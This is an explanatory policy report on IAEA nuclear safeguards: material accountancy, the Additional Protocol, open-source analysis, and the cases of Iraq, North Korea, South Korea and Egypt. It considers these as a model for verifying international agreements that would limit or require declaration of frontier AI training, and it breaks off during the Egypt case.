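# IAEA safeguards based on open sources and trade data as a model for AI verification

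## Nuclear safeguards and the problem of a secret AI project

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks whether states keep their promises not to use nuclear material for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Any arms-control promise raises the question of how outsiders could learn that a state is building something it has promised not to build, or has not reported. Inspectors can measure what a government shows them, but a plant that the government never mentions is harder to find. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has looked for such plants partly by using sources outside the state's control, such as news reports, scientific papers, satellite images and trade records.

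Governments may one day make similar promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Someone would then have to find out whether a state was secretly training such a model. Whether the nuclear method could help depends on how it works, starting with the treaty it is based on.

### The treaty and the agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains. Five members qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They undertake not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them to make them. Every other member undertakes not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA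 safeguards so that the other members can check that they comply.

In return, the treaty preserves every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to share equipment and know-how for it. All members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material involved comes under safeguards.

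This bargain leaves a lot of dangerous activity legal. A state without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which are the hard steps in making a bomb, as long as the purpose is peaceful and the material is under safeguards. So inspectors usually look for material that has gone missing or that a state never reported, and seldom for a bomb itself.

The IAEA, whose statute dates from 1956, is older than the treaty, and each state signs its own agreement with the agency. The template for states without nuclear weapons is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Under an agreement on this model, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and thorium in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere, for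 the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes to nuclear explosives. The agreement does not cover mining and ore processing, and a state can withdraw material for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the agency.

Much of the template protects the inspected state. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must keep commercial and industrial secrets. A state can refuse particular inspectors, and can insist that the agency study sensitive plant designs on the state's own premises. But one provision lets the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, act without proof that a state diverted material. The Board can act on a finding that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", once the state has had a reasonable chance to reassure it. Under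 the IAEA's statute, that can lead to a report to the UN Security Council, so a state can be reported for obstructing the checks even if no one finds that material is missing.

IAEA safeguards cover many countries but are weaker in some. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency also applied safeguards that year in the five nuclear-weapon states, under voluntary agreements, and in India, Israel and Pakistan, under agreements that cover only specified items. In a nuclear-weapon state, the agency chooses which facilities to safeguard from a list the state has offered. China and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are, both have this lighter arrangement, so an AI agreement that copied the NPT's division of states would be weakest in the countries that most need verification.

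### Counting the material

The core of a comprehensive safeguards agreement is material accountancy, which is essentially a stocktake. The operator divides a plant into zones, called material balance areas, and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time the operator also measures everything inside. Inspectors then check the books against measurements of their own. Here is an invented balance for a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel:

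| Item | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured | 120 |
| Receipts | + 800 |
| Shipments | − 790 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 130 |
| Closing stock, measured | 126 |
| Unexplained difference | 4 |

The agency calls the last line "material unaccounted for", or MUF. MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E, where P_B is the opening stock, X the receipts, Y the shipments and P_E the closing stock. In the example, MUF is (120 + 800 − 790) − 126 = 4 kg.

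Whether a difference of 4 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. Where material comes as countable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero and anything else needs an explanation. With powders and liquids, some difference is expected because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% when an operator closes a balance. That is 8 kg for the 800 kg that entered this plant, so a difference of 4 kg is unremarkable.

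The agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, is also 8 kg. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and inspectors raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds 13 kg, so that a plant with nothing stolen sets it off in about one period in twenty. A thief who took 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about one time in four. At a plant ten times the size, with the same percentage error, the standard deviation would be 80 kg. This is one reason the agency uses seals and cameras as well as accounting, and some large plants report their stocks almost continuously instead of waiting for the annual count.

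For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. These figures are planning values that allow for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* corrects the common belief that they are the minimum needed for a bomb. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how much missing material they must be able to notice, and the time needed to turn that material into bomb parts to decide how soon they must notice it. The IAEA estimates that time at 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

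### Diversion and undeclared production

Accountancy is good at detecting diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use. It is much less able to detect material that was never declared. A state could enrich uranium from its own ore at a hidden plant for years while the accounts at every declared site still balanced.

Misuse of a declared facility falls between these cases. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts unreported uranium into a safeguarded reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and then removes it. All the declared fuel is still present, but the state has new plutonium that nobody has counted.

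A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material a state should have declared, whether or not it did so. But for a long time the IAEA had no good way to look for undeclared material. According to one of its booklets on strengthened safeguards, the agency later aimed to give credible assurance about the absence of undeclared material and activities as well as about declared material. That effort led to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that expands what a state declares and where inspectors may go.

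Searching for activities that a government has not declared overlaps with spying, but verification and spying happen on different terms. Verification starts from a commitment that a state has made, and inspectors work with rights that the state has granted them. They report a conclusion to other governments, and the state can answer it. An intelligence service works for one government, needs no consent from its target and can keep its findings to itself. It may also seek information that has nothing to do with any treaty. The use of open sources shares features with both. Nobody needs a state's permission to read its scientists' papers or buy satellite images of its territory, but the IAEA uses this material only to check whether it fits what the state has declared.

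### What a secret AI project would need

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well on its training material. Training one takes specialised chips, data centres to hold them, electricity, data and skilled people.

Researchers call the processing that chips do during training "compute" and measure it in individual operations (FLOP). As an illustration in round numbers, if a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, 100,000 such chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site needs 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of more than 100,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per second, so the same total takes fewer of them. The chips also have to exchange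 results constantly during training, so developers prefer to put them close together, in buildings with heavy cooling and large power connections.

Data and people are less conspicuous. The data include text, computer code, images, and exercises with answers that a program can check. Much of this is on the public internet and can be copied without a physical shipment. The staff are researchers who know how to design the training and engineers who can keep a huge cluster running when parts of it fail. They have careers and colleagues, and often a publication record that may suddenly stop if they join a secret project.

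The comparison with plutonium is weakest for the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk drive. A state could also skip the original training by stealing a model or downloading one whose developer has published the weights. Someone searching for a secret project therefore has little hope of spotting the model itself and is mostly looking for the means of producing it.

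### Three promises a state could make

What counts as a secret project depends on what the state has promised. The simplest promise is a ban on building AI of a certain kind. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an illustrative treaty meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Under a ban, any project of the forbidden kind is a breach, however small and wherever it is. A proven case is therefore easy to judge, but proof may be hard to get, since a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look just like one that runs permitted services. The state might hide the whole site, or it might use a data centre that inspectors already know about, much like the operator with the unreported uranium.

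A compute cap would permit training up to a set number of operations. Large clusters would stay legal, and whether a state broke the cap would depend on how long it ran them and for what purpose. A cluster of 100,000 of the chips described above would pass a cap of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would take 289 days. Inspectors who count a state's chips can therefore estimate how soon it could pass the cap, but not whether it has. Chips are discrete objects, like fuel assemblies, so inspectors could count them without the measurement errors of a plutonium plant, but operations leave behind no material to measure later. The cap would also be less stable than the 8 kg figure for plutonium, because the physics of plutonium does not change, while developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

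The third possibility is a duty to report, under which states would have to declare their large data centres or large training runs but would not have to limit them. An otherwise lawful project would become a breach if the state left it off its declaration, much as undeclared enrichment does under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors would have an easier case to make, because they would need to show only that a large data centre exists and that the declaration omits it, not what its machines were computing. However, a state could report everything honestly and still build whatever it liked.

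The NPT system combines a ban on weapons with a duty to report the material for making them, and an AI agreement could likewise combine a ban with a reporting duty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews existing proposals and recommends a treaty of its own. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings call for urgent work on international law.

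As of early December 2026, however, no treaty in force imposes on states a ban, a compute cap or a duty to report. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The Council of Europe (2026), which sponsors it, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is a different subject from who trains which AI systems. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page lists the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026 but gives no date of entry into force.

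After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. This agreement covers how AI is used and would not stop either country from training any AI system. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

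## The Additional Protocol: declarations and access for finding undeclared activity

A state's nuclear declaration is incorrect if what it says is false, for example because some of the listed material is missing, and incomplete if it omits material or plants the state should have listed. Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors checked correctness carefully but paid little attention to completeness. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, attribute this partly to the wording of INFCIRC/153 and partly to the way the agency and its members applied it. The cases of Iraq and North Korea, within about two years of each other, then showed how much undeclared activity this approach could miss.

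### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and regular inspections. It had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre. It had also declared the uranium concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal, and it did not misuse that material. An inspector comparing Iraq's records with its stock would have found few discrepancies.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq, and inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium and run electromagnetic separators. These use a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in a slightly different place from the heavier uranium-238. Elsewhere, Iraq had built two production plants for electromagnetic separation,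 at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and a centrifuge plant at Al Furat, although some of these were not yet working.

Inspectors had been right next to some of this work, but their routine access was limited to declared facilities and, within them, to "strategic points", the places where the state and the agency had agreed that measurements would be enough.

Iraq could also legally keep parts of the programme secret. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore, but the concentrate was too impure for the full reporting rules to apply. Workshops that made centrifuge rotors or magnet parts contained no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to report them. Foreign suppliers did not have to tell the IAEA what equipment they had sold. Iraq did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so it could lawfully build most of Al Furat without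 telling the IAEA.

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992. Its first declaration included a reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. North Korea said the plant had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single run, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where staff had handled it, and the results pointed to several runs.

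This kind of dating works for plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has built up, so a higher ratio of americium to plutonium-241 means the plutonium was separated longer ago. Different ratios between samples suggest different reprocessing runs.

The samples contradicted North Korea's account of its past activity but did not show how much plutonium it had made. Radioactive waste from the plant would have helped settle that. American satellite images showed two disguised structures nearby that looked like waste stores, but North Korea called them military sites and refused to let inspectors in. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection, a rarely used power to inspect places beyond the usual ones. The Board of Governors demanded that North Korea accept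 it within three months. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported it to the Security Council, which did not get the inspectors in either.

So the IAEA could catch an incomplete declaration with the powers it already had, at least when the evidence lay at or beside a declared site. It is less clear that the agency could have caught Iraq. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the Gulf War, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence.

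### Did the old agreement already require completeness?

After Iraq, it mattered whether the IAEA had failed to use its powers or had never had them. The argument that INFCIRC/153 already required it to check completeness has four steps:

1. In paragraph 1 of the IAEA's text, the state accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not it has declared it.
2. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of this material, in the IAEA's wording.
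3. The agency cannot ensure this by looking only at what a state has listed, because a state could then escape safeguards by leaving something off the list.
4. The agency therefore has a right and a duty to check whether the list leaves anything out.

The objection starts from a phrase in both paragraphs, "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement". Those terms specify what inspectors may do, and most of them concern declared facilities. On this reading, states accepted a broad aim but agreed to pursue it only with the listed tools, and the agency cannot derive new powers from a statement of purpose. Governments set the limits deliberately, after bargaining in 1970 and 1971 over how costly and intrusive inspections should be. A critic could add that negotiating a new protocol later looks like an admission that the old agreement fell short.

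However, paragraph 73 of the agreement also provides for special inspections, which let the agency seek further information or access to other places when what it has is not adequate for its task. This power would have little use if only declared material mattered. The agency's members also acted as if verifying completeness was already its job. In September 1991, the IAEA's General Conference, where all its member states meet, asked the Director General to verify the completeness of South Africa's declaration. Inspectors there investigated a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert. Their questions contributed to South Africa's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The Board's demand to North Korea also came in 1993, and both cases predate the Additional Protocol.

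This makes a fairly strong case that the IAEA had a duty to look for hidden plants. The objection is more convincing about the means of finding them. Governments came to see a special inspection as an accusation, and a Director General who wanted one needed a compelling case for the Board. To carry out its duty, the agency needed a way to ask about a building without starting a diplomatic crisis.

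### Programme 93+2

The IAEA developed its response through Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and had about two years to finish before the NPT's members met in 1995. Hooper (1995), a director in the safeguards department, explained that the programme's ideas covered both declared and undeclared activities and also aimed to make existing inspections cheaper.

The agency's staff were cautious when they took the programme to the Board in March 1995. According to an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, they set out possible measures with their financial and legal implications but made no proposals, and the chairman noted that the Board had approved none of the measures. The staff then divided the programme into Part 1, the measures that the agency could take under its existing authority, and Part 2, those that needed new authority. The IAEA (1996) reported that the General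 Conference asked for early action on Part 1 and clear proposals on Part 2.

According to the IAEA, inspectors began collecting environmental samples and making unannounced inspections in dozens of countries in early 1996, under Part 1. An inspector typically takes a sample by wiping a surface with a cloth. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures the isotopes in individual particles. Even one particle of highly enriched uranium needs an explanation if the building supposedly handles only natural uranium. The Board had already addressed the 180-day gap in 1992 by asking states for design information as soon as they decide to build a plant.

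Part 2 became the Model Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540. A committee open to all the agency's members negotiated it between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it that May.

### What a state has to declare

Article 2 widens the declaration from nuclear material to the activities around it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the full text. Its main items correspond closely to what Iraq had been able to leave out:

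| Article | What the state declares | The gap in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | Development of enrichment equipment |
| 2.a(iii) | Every building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map | Undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha |
| 2.a(iv) | The scale of manufacture of listed items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes | Workshops for centrifuge parts |
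| 2.a(v)–(vi) | Mines, ore-processing plants and larger stocks of impure uranium | Concentrate from Iraqi ore |
| 2.a(ix) | Exports of listed nuclear equipment | Foreign suppliers' sales |
| 2.a(x) | Approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years | Plants still under construction |

The state must send most of this within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year. It reports exports every quarter. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm a shipment, which gives it two governments' accounts of the same transaction.

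Reporting requirements are weaker for private research. If a company studies enrichment or reprocessing without nuclear material and without state backing, the government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report it. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt.

The equipment lists are also narrower than some governments wanted. They leave out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, although a secret programme may need many of them. The agency once proposed that states report imports as well as exports and that it verify both, but the negotiators kept only export reporting.

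A cheating government will probably leave its secret workshop off its declaration, but the omission is now itself a breach. Before the protocol, the agency would have had to show that nuclear material was involved. Now it can object to an unreported rotor factory that has never held uranium. It can also object earlier, because engineers normally spend a long time making and testing rotors before they put uranium into a centrifuge. An AI agreement would have to rely on declarations of this kind throughout, since a training run uses no special material for inspectors to weigh.

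### Where inspectors may go

The protocol calls its visits "complementary access", and the grounds for a visit depend on the place. At a declared nuclear site, inspectors may ask to see any building to check for undeclared activity, even if nothing seems wrong. The same applies to declared mines and declared stocks of impure uranium. For a research laboratory or a rotor workshop elsewhere, the agency must first have a question about the declaration or find an inconsistency in it.

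The agency may also select a place that the state has not declared. Inspectors first take environmental samples there, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter. If a state is "unable" to give access to such a place, or to a declared laboratory or workshop away from a nuclear site, it must try to satisfy the agency in some other way. A reluctant government could exploit that wording to avoid giving access.

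Article 4 requires at least 24 hours' written notice, stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for other work, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay the inspectors' work. A day is long enough to move documents or small equipment, but removing every particle from a building where uranium has been processed is much harder, so sampling is useful even with advance notice.

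Article 4 also forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors count nuclear material on a regular schedule, but they may not visit every listed laboratory and workshop each year. This suited governments that worried about the cost and burden of inspections. Inspectors might therefore never visit many of the declared places, and a declaration that has raised no problems has not necessarily been confirmed. The agency also needs other information to decide which places to visit.

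Under Article 7, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security or information that would help others build nuclear weapons. An operator might cover a machine or a control panel while inspectors take samples around it. The state may tell the agency in advance where it expects to need such arrangements. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The article does not appoint anyone to decide when a cover hides too much, so the state and the agency have to negotiate.

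### How the agency resolves an inconsistency

Suppose a state declares that a building on a nuclear site is used for storage, but a satellite image shows far more cooling equipment than storage should need. Article 4 requires the IAEA to give the state a chance to clarify before it requests access, unless a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, the agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

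The state might reply that the building now holds refrigerated chemicals. If the agency is not satisfied, it gives notice of a visit. Inspectors look inside, measure radiation and take samples. At a declared factory away from the site, they could also examine production and shipping records. The agency must tell the state within 60 days what it did, and report the results within 30 days of establishing them. If the inspectors find refrigerators, the state corrects its declaration and the matter ends. If the laboratory finds enriched uranium in the samples, the agency asks more questions and may visit other places. If the state still does not explain itself, the agency can report it to the Board.

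This process answers a particular question, so clean samples from the store would provide little evidence about a building on the other side of the country.

### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea is a useful test because the IAEA was already suspicious before the protocol came into force. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the agency asked in December 2002 and again in April 2003 to visit a laser research centre at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon. The visits would have been voluntary transparency measures, and South Korea refused both requests.

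South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. Inspectors visited the centre in March, but the country would not let them take samples until it had submitted its Article 2 declaration. It still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

The declaration arrived on 23 August, about when it was due, and contradicted that. Scientists at the institute had enriched uranium in early 2000. They used lasers tuned to uranium-235 to give its atoms an electric charge in a vapour, so that a collector could pull them out. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal, which contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10.2% on average and 77% at most. The product held roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the agency's significant quantity of 25 kg.

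The government said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004, and that the institute's president alone had authorised them. The protocol was probably an important reason for the disclosure, although South Korea should already have reported the experiments under its ordinary safeguards agreement because they used nuclear material. By the summer of 2004, though, it had to sign a formal declaration about its research, and inspectors were waiting to take samples at the centre. A false declaration would have been much riskier than an earlier refusal to discuss the subject.

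South Korea's disclosure also left out some of its work on converting uranium to metal, which came to light only through the inspections that followed. South Korean scientists had produced about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s and had used a little of it in the laser experiments.

An older plutonium case shows how slowly the agency could move without the protocol. In November 1997, it found two particles containing plutonium in samples from hot cells (shielded rooms) at a research reactor in Seoul. The technique was new, so agency staff treated the result with caution. They raised it with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. Another set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. On 31 March 2004, more than six years after the first result, South Korea admitted that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation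 experiment in 1982. The fuel they used contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium.

In October 2004, after the agency asked about something it had found in open sources, South Korea reported a third activity, an attempt by its scientists to enrich uranium chemically between 1979 and 1981. They had hoped to show that enrichment to 3% was feasible but reached 0.72%, barely above the natural level.

The IAEA concluded that the quantities were not significant and found no sign that the experiments had continued, but it called the failures to report them a matter of serious concern. The Board shared that concern but closed its discussion on 26 November 2004 (IAEA 2004) without formally finding non-compliance. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* disputes this outcome and describes the South Korean breaches, along with others in Egypt, as effectively cases of non-compliance. The inspectors had established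 most of the facts by then, but it was up to governments to decide whether to call them non-compliance.

### Which states have accepted the protocol

The protocol binds only states that choose to accept it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the European Union diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which brings the total to 146. All but six also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A state needs both before the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

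The other six are India and the five nuclear-weapon states, whose protocols differ a good deal. The United States accepted all the measures in the model text. China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with states without nuclear weapons, so their protocols largely exclude purely domestic work.

Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Many of them have little or no nuclear activity. The more important states without a protocol at the end of 2025 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, none of which had signed one.

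Brazil objects to the Additional Protocol on grounds of fairness and secrecy. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new safeguards commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and it has long guarded the design of its centrifuges. Argentina and Brazil already inspect each other through a joint agency, and both have presented this arrangement as evidence that they can be trusted without a protocol.

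Egypt objects to taking on more obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East (Xinhua, *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East*, 2026).

Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It began applying it provisionally in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six major powers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions. Inspectors lost the protocol's declarations and visits in Iran, the country where many governments most wanted them.

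## Open sources: news, scientific papers and satellite images

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask about a building that a state has not declared, but they first need a reason to single it out. Sometimes that reason comes from a newspaper, a physics journal or a commercial satellite image.

*Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) describes how the IAEA's safeguards department uses open-source information. The paper defines this as information generally available to the public, whether from government agencies, companies, universities, the news media or commercial databases. The agency pays for some of it, including subscriptions to scientific databases and images from commercial satellite operators.

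### The legal basis

The template for comprehensive safeguards agreements has no article on newspapers or satellite images. The case for using them rests mainly on the IAEA's duty to check that states' declarations are complete. Safeguards agreements also provide for the agency to keep up with technology. Egypt's, for example, requires it to take full account of technological developments. *OSIS 2.0* (2018), a summary of a talk at the agency's safeguards symposium, describes the agency's mandate as basing safeguards on all relevant information about a state's nuclear activities.

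A government might object that it never agreed to the use of open sources. The objection is weak while analysts only read what is public, but stronger when the agency asks the government to explain what they have read. The government can then reasonably want to know that the source is genuine and that a rival did not plant it.

The IAEA also has to keep information confidential. Under Egypt's agreement, it may not publish or pass on information it obtains while implementing the agreement, although it may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work. An outside researcher can therefore buy the same satellite image as the agency but usually cannot find out how the agency interpreted it.

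### From a newspaper to a country file

In the mid-1990s, the agency began storing open-source material in a database called the Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first, staff did most of the work manually. According to *OSIS 2.0*, they searched the internet, saved web pages as PDF files and ran scripts to load them into the database.

By 2009 the process was much larger. Barletta and colleagues report that the department's search procedures filtered thousands of items a day, and that analysts then reviewed hundreds of them. For example, a provincial newspaper article about a state chemical company building a hydrogen fluoride plant would have to pass the filter before an analyst reviewed it. Hydrogen fluoride has many ordinary uses, but it is also needed to turn uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich.

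This step is difficult because a stricter filter leaves analysts less to read but loses more of the important items. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 items arrive in a day and 20 of them matter. A filter that catches 90% of the important items and wrongly passes 5% of the rest would give the analysts 18 important items and 249 useless ones. It would lose two important items a day, or about 730 a year. A stricter filter might catch 70% of the important items and pass 1% of the rest. The analysts would then have 64 items to read instead of 267, but they would lose six important items a day. The right setting depends on how many analysts there are and how likely a lost story is to turn up again elsewhere.

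In 2009 the IAEA had too few people to translate in-house every article in a language its analysts did not read, and it was still evaluating machine translation. It used regional collection centres, which member states helped to set up, and recruited analysts with language skills.

An analyst then has to judge whether the article is relevant and reliable. A hydrogen fluoride plant is more relevant in a country that mines uranium than in one with no nuclear activity. Reliability depends on how the reporter could have known about the plant and whether anyone else has independently confirmed the story. Ten websites that copy the same article count as one source, but the company's annual report or a public tender for the plant's equipment would count as a second.

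The IAEA then compares this information with what the state has declared. Open sources matter most for the parts of a declaration that inspectors cannot check by measuring nuclear material. Barletta and colleagues name several such items from the Additional Protocol, including research without nuclear material and plans for future plants. If the state has declared a plan to convert uranium, the new chemical plant is consistent with that declaration. If it has declared no such plan, the plant is a reason to look further, though it might just supply a refrigerant factory.

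The article can reach the people who evaluate the country in several ways. In 2009, the most urgent items went into a daily email newsletter for the whole department, and analysts sent others directly to the colleagues who needed them. Items from the daily review also went into OSIS, which sorts material by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, so someone studying enrichment could find the article years later. Analysts also compiled a "State file" of technical material and political and economic background for each country's regular evaluation. They prepared more than 100 of these files a year.

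The IAEA does this work with a fairly small staff. Around 870 people work in its safeguards department, according to the IAEA's magazine, and about 275 of them are inspectors.

### What a scientific paper can give away

Scientists describe their work in detail because their careers depend on it. A journal article usually names the people who did an experiment, their employers and the equipment they used, and it often names the funder too. Any of these details can be a clue, though each usually has an innocent explanation.

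| Part of the paper | Possible clue | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Work on an enrichment method the state has not declared | Basic research, which the state need not declare |
| Co-authors | A university chemist writes with military engineers | They studied together |
| Affiliations | An institute that is missing from the declaration | A new name for a declared institute |
| Equipment | A furnace or laser suited to handling uranium metal | The laboratory uses it for other metals |
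| Acknowledgements | Thanks for samples irradiated in a particular reactor | The reactor makes medical isotopes |

A single paper is rarely conclusive, so analysts look for patterns across many. They can draw a network of authors, with a line between any two who have written together. If a group of laser physicists starts to publish with metallurgists and uranium chemists, the new lines may show that someone has brought together the skills for laser enrichment. The network is better evidence of what a country's scientists can do than of what its government intends, because a country with a strong civilian nuclear industry will have most of the same specialists. Software can also sort papers by the words they use, which helps when a country's scientists publish thousands a year. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA uses machine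 learning on publications and satellite images to help verify that states' declarations are complete.

A sudden lack of papers can be informative too. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for reactions to his work on fission and found that American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. That April he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, although Soviet spies had already reported on the British project. Flerov noticed the gap because he followed the field and knew who ought to have been publishing. But some scientists stop publishing because they retire or run out of money.

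### Egypt's published experiments

Egypt is a good test of what the scientific literature can reveal. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's inquiry there began with open-source documents by current and former staff of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority. The agency followed these up in 2004 and reported to its Board in February 2005.

The IAEA found unreported nuclear material and work in Egypt. Goldschmidt (2009) lists 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of imported thorium compounds and some unused fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Egyptian scientists had dissolved some of the rods and irradiated uranium and thorium in undeclared experiments. Dawn reported at the time that Egypt had also failed to give the agency design information for a plant that could be used in making plutonium.

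The quantities were small. If the tetrafluoride was made from natural uranium, it contained about 51 kg of uranium, including less than 0.4 kg of uranium-235. Egypt had no enrichment plant. The government said that it and the IAEA had "differing interpretations" of its obligations. It also told the agency that it had been unsure whether it had to report small quantities used in research.

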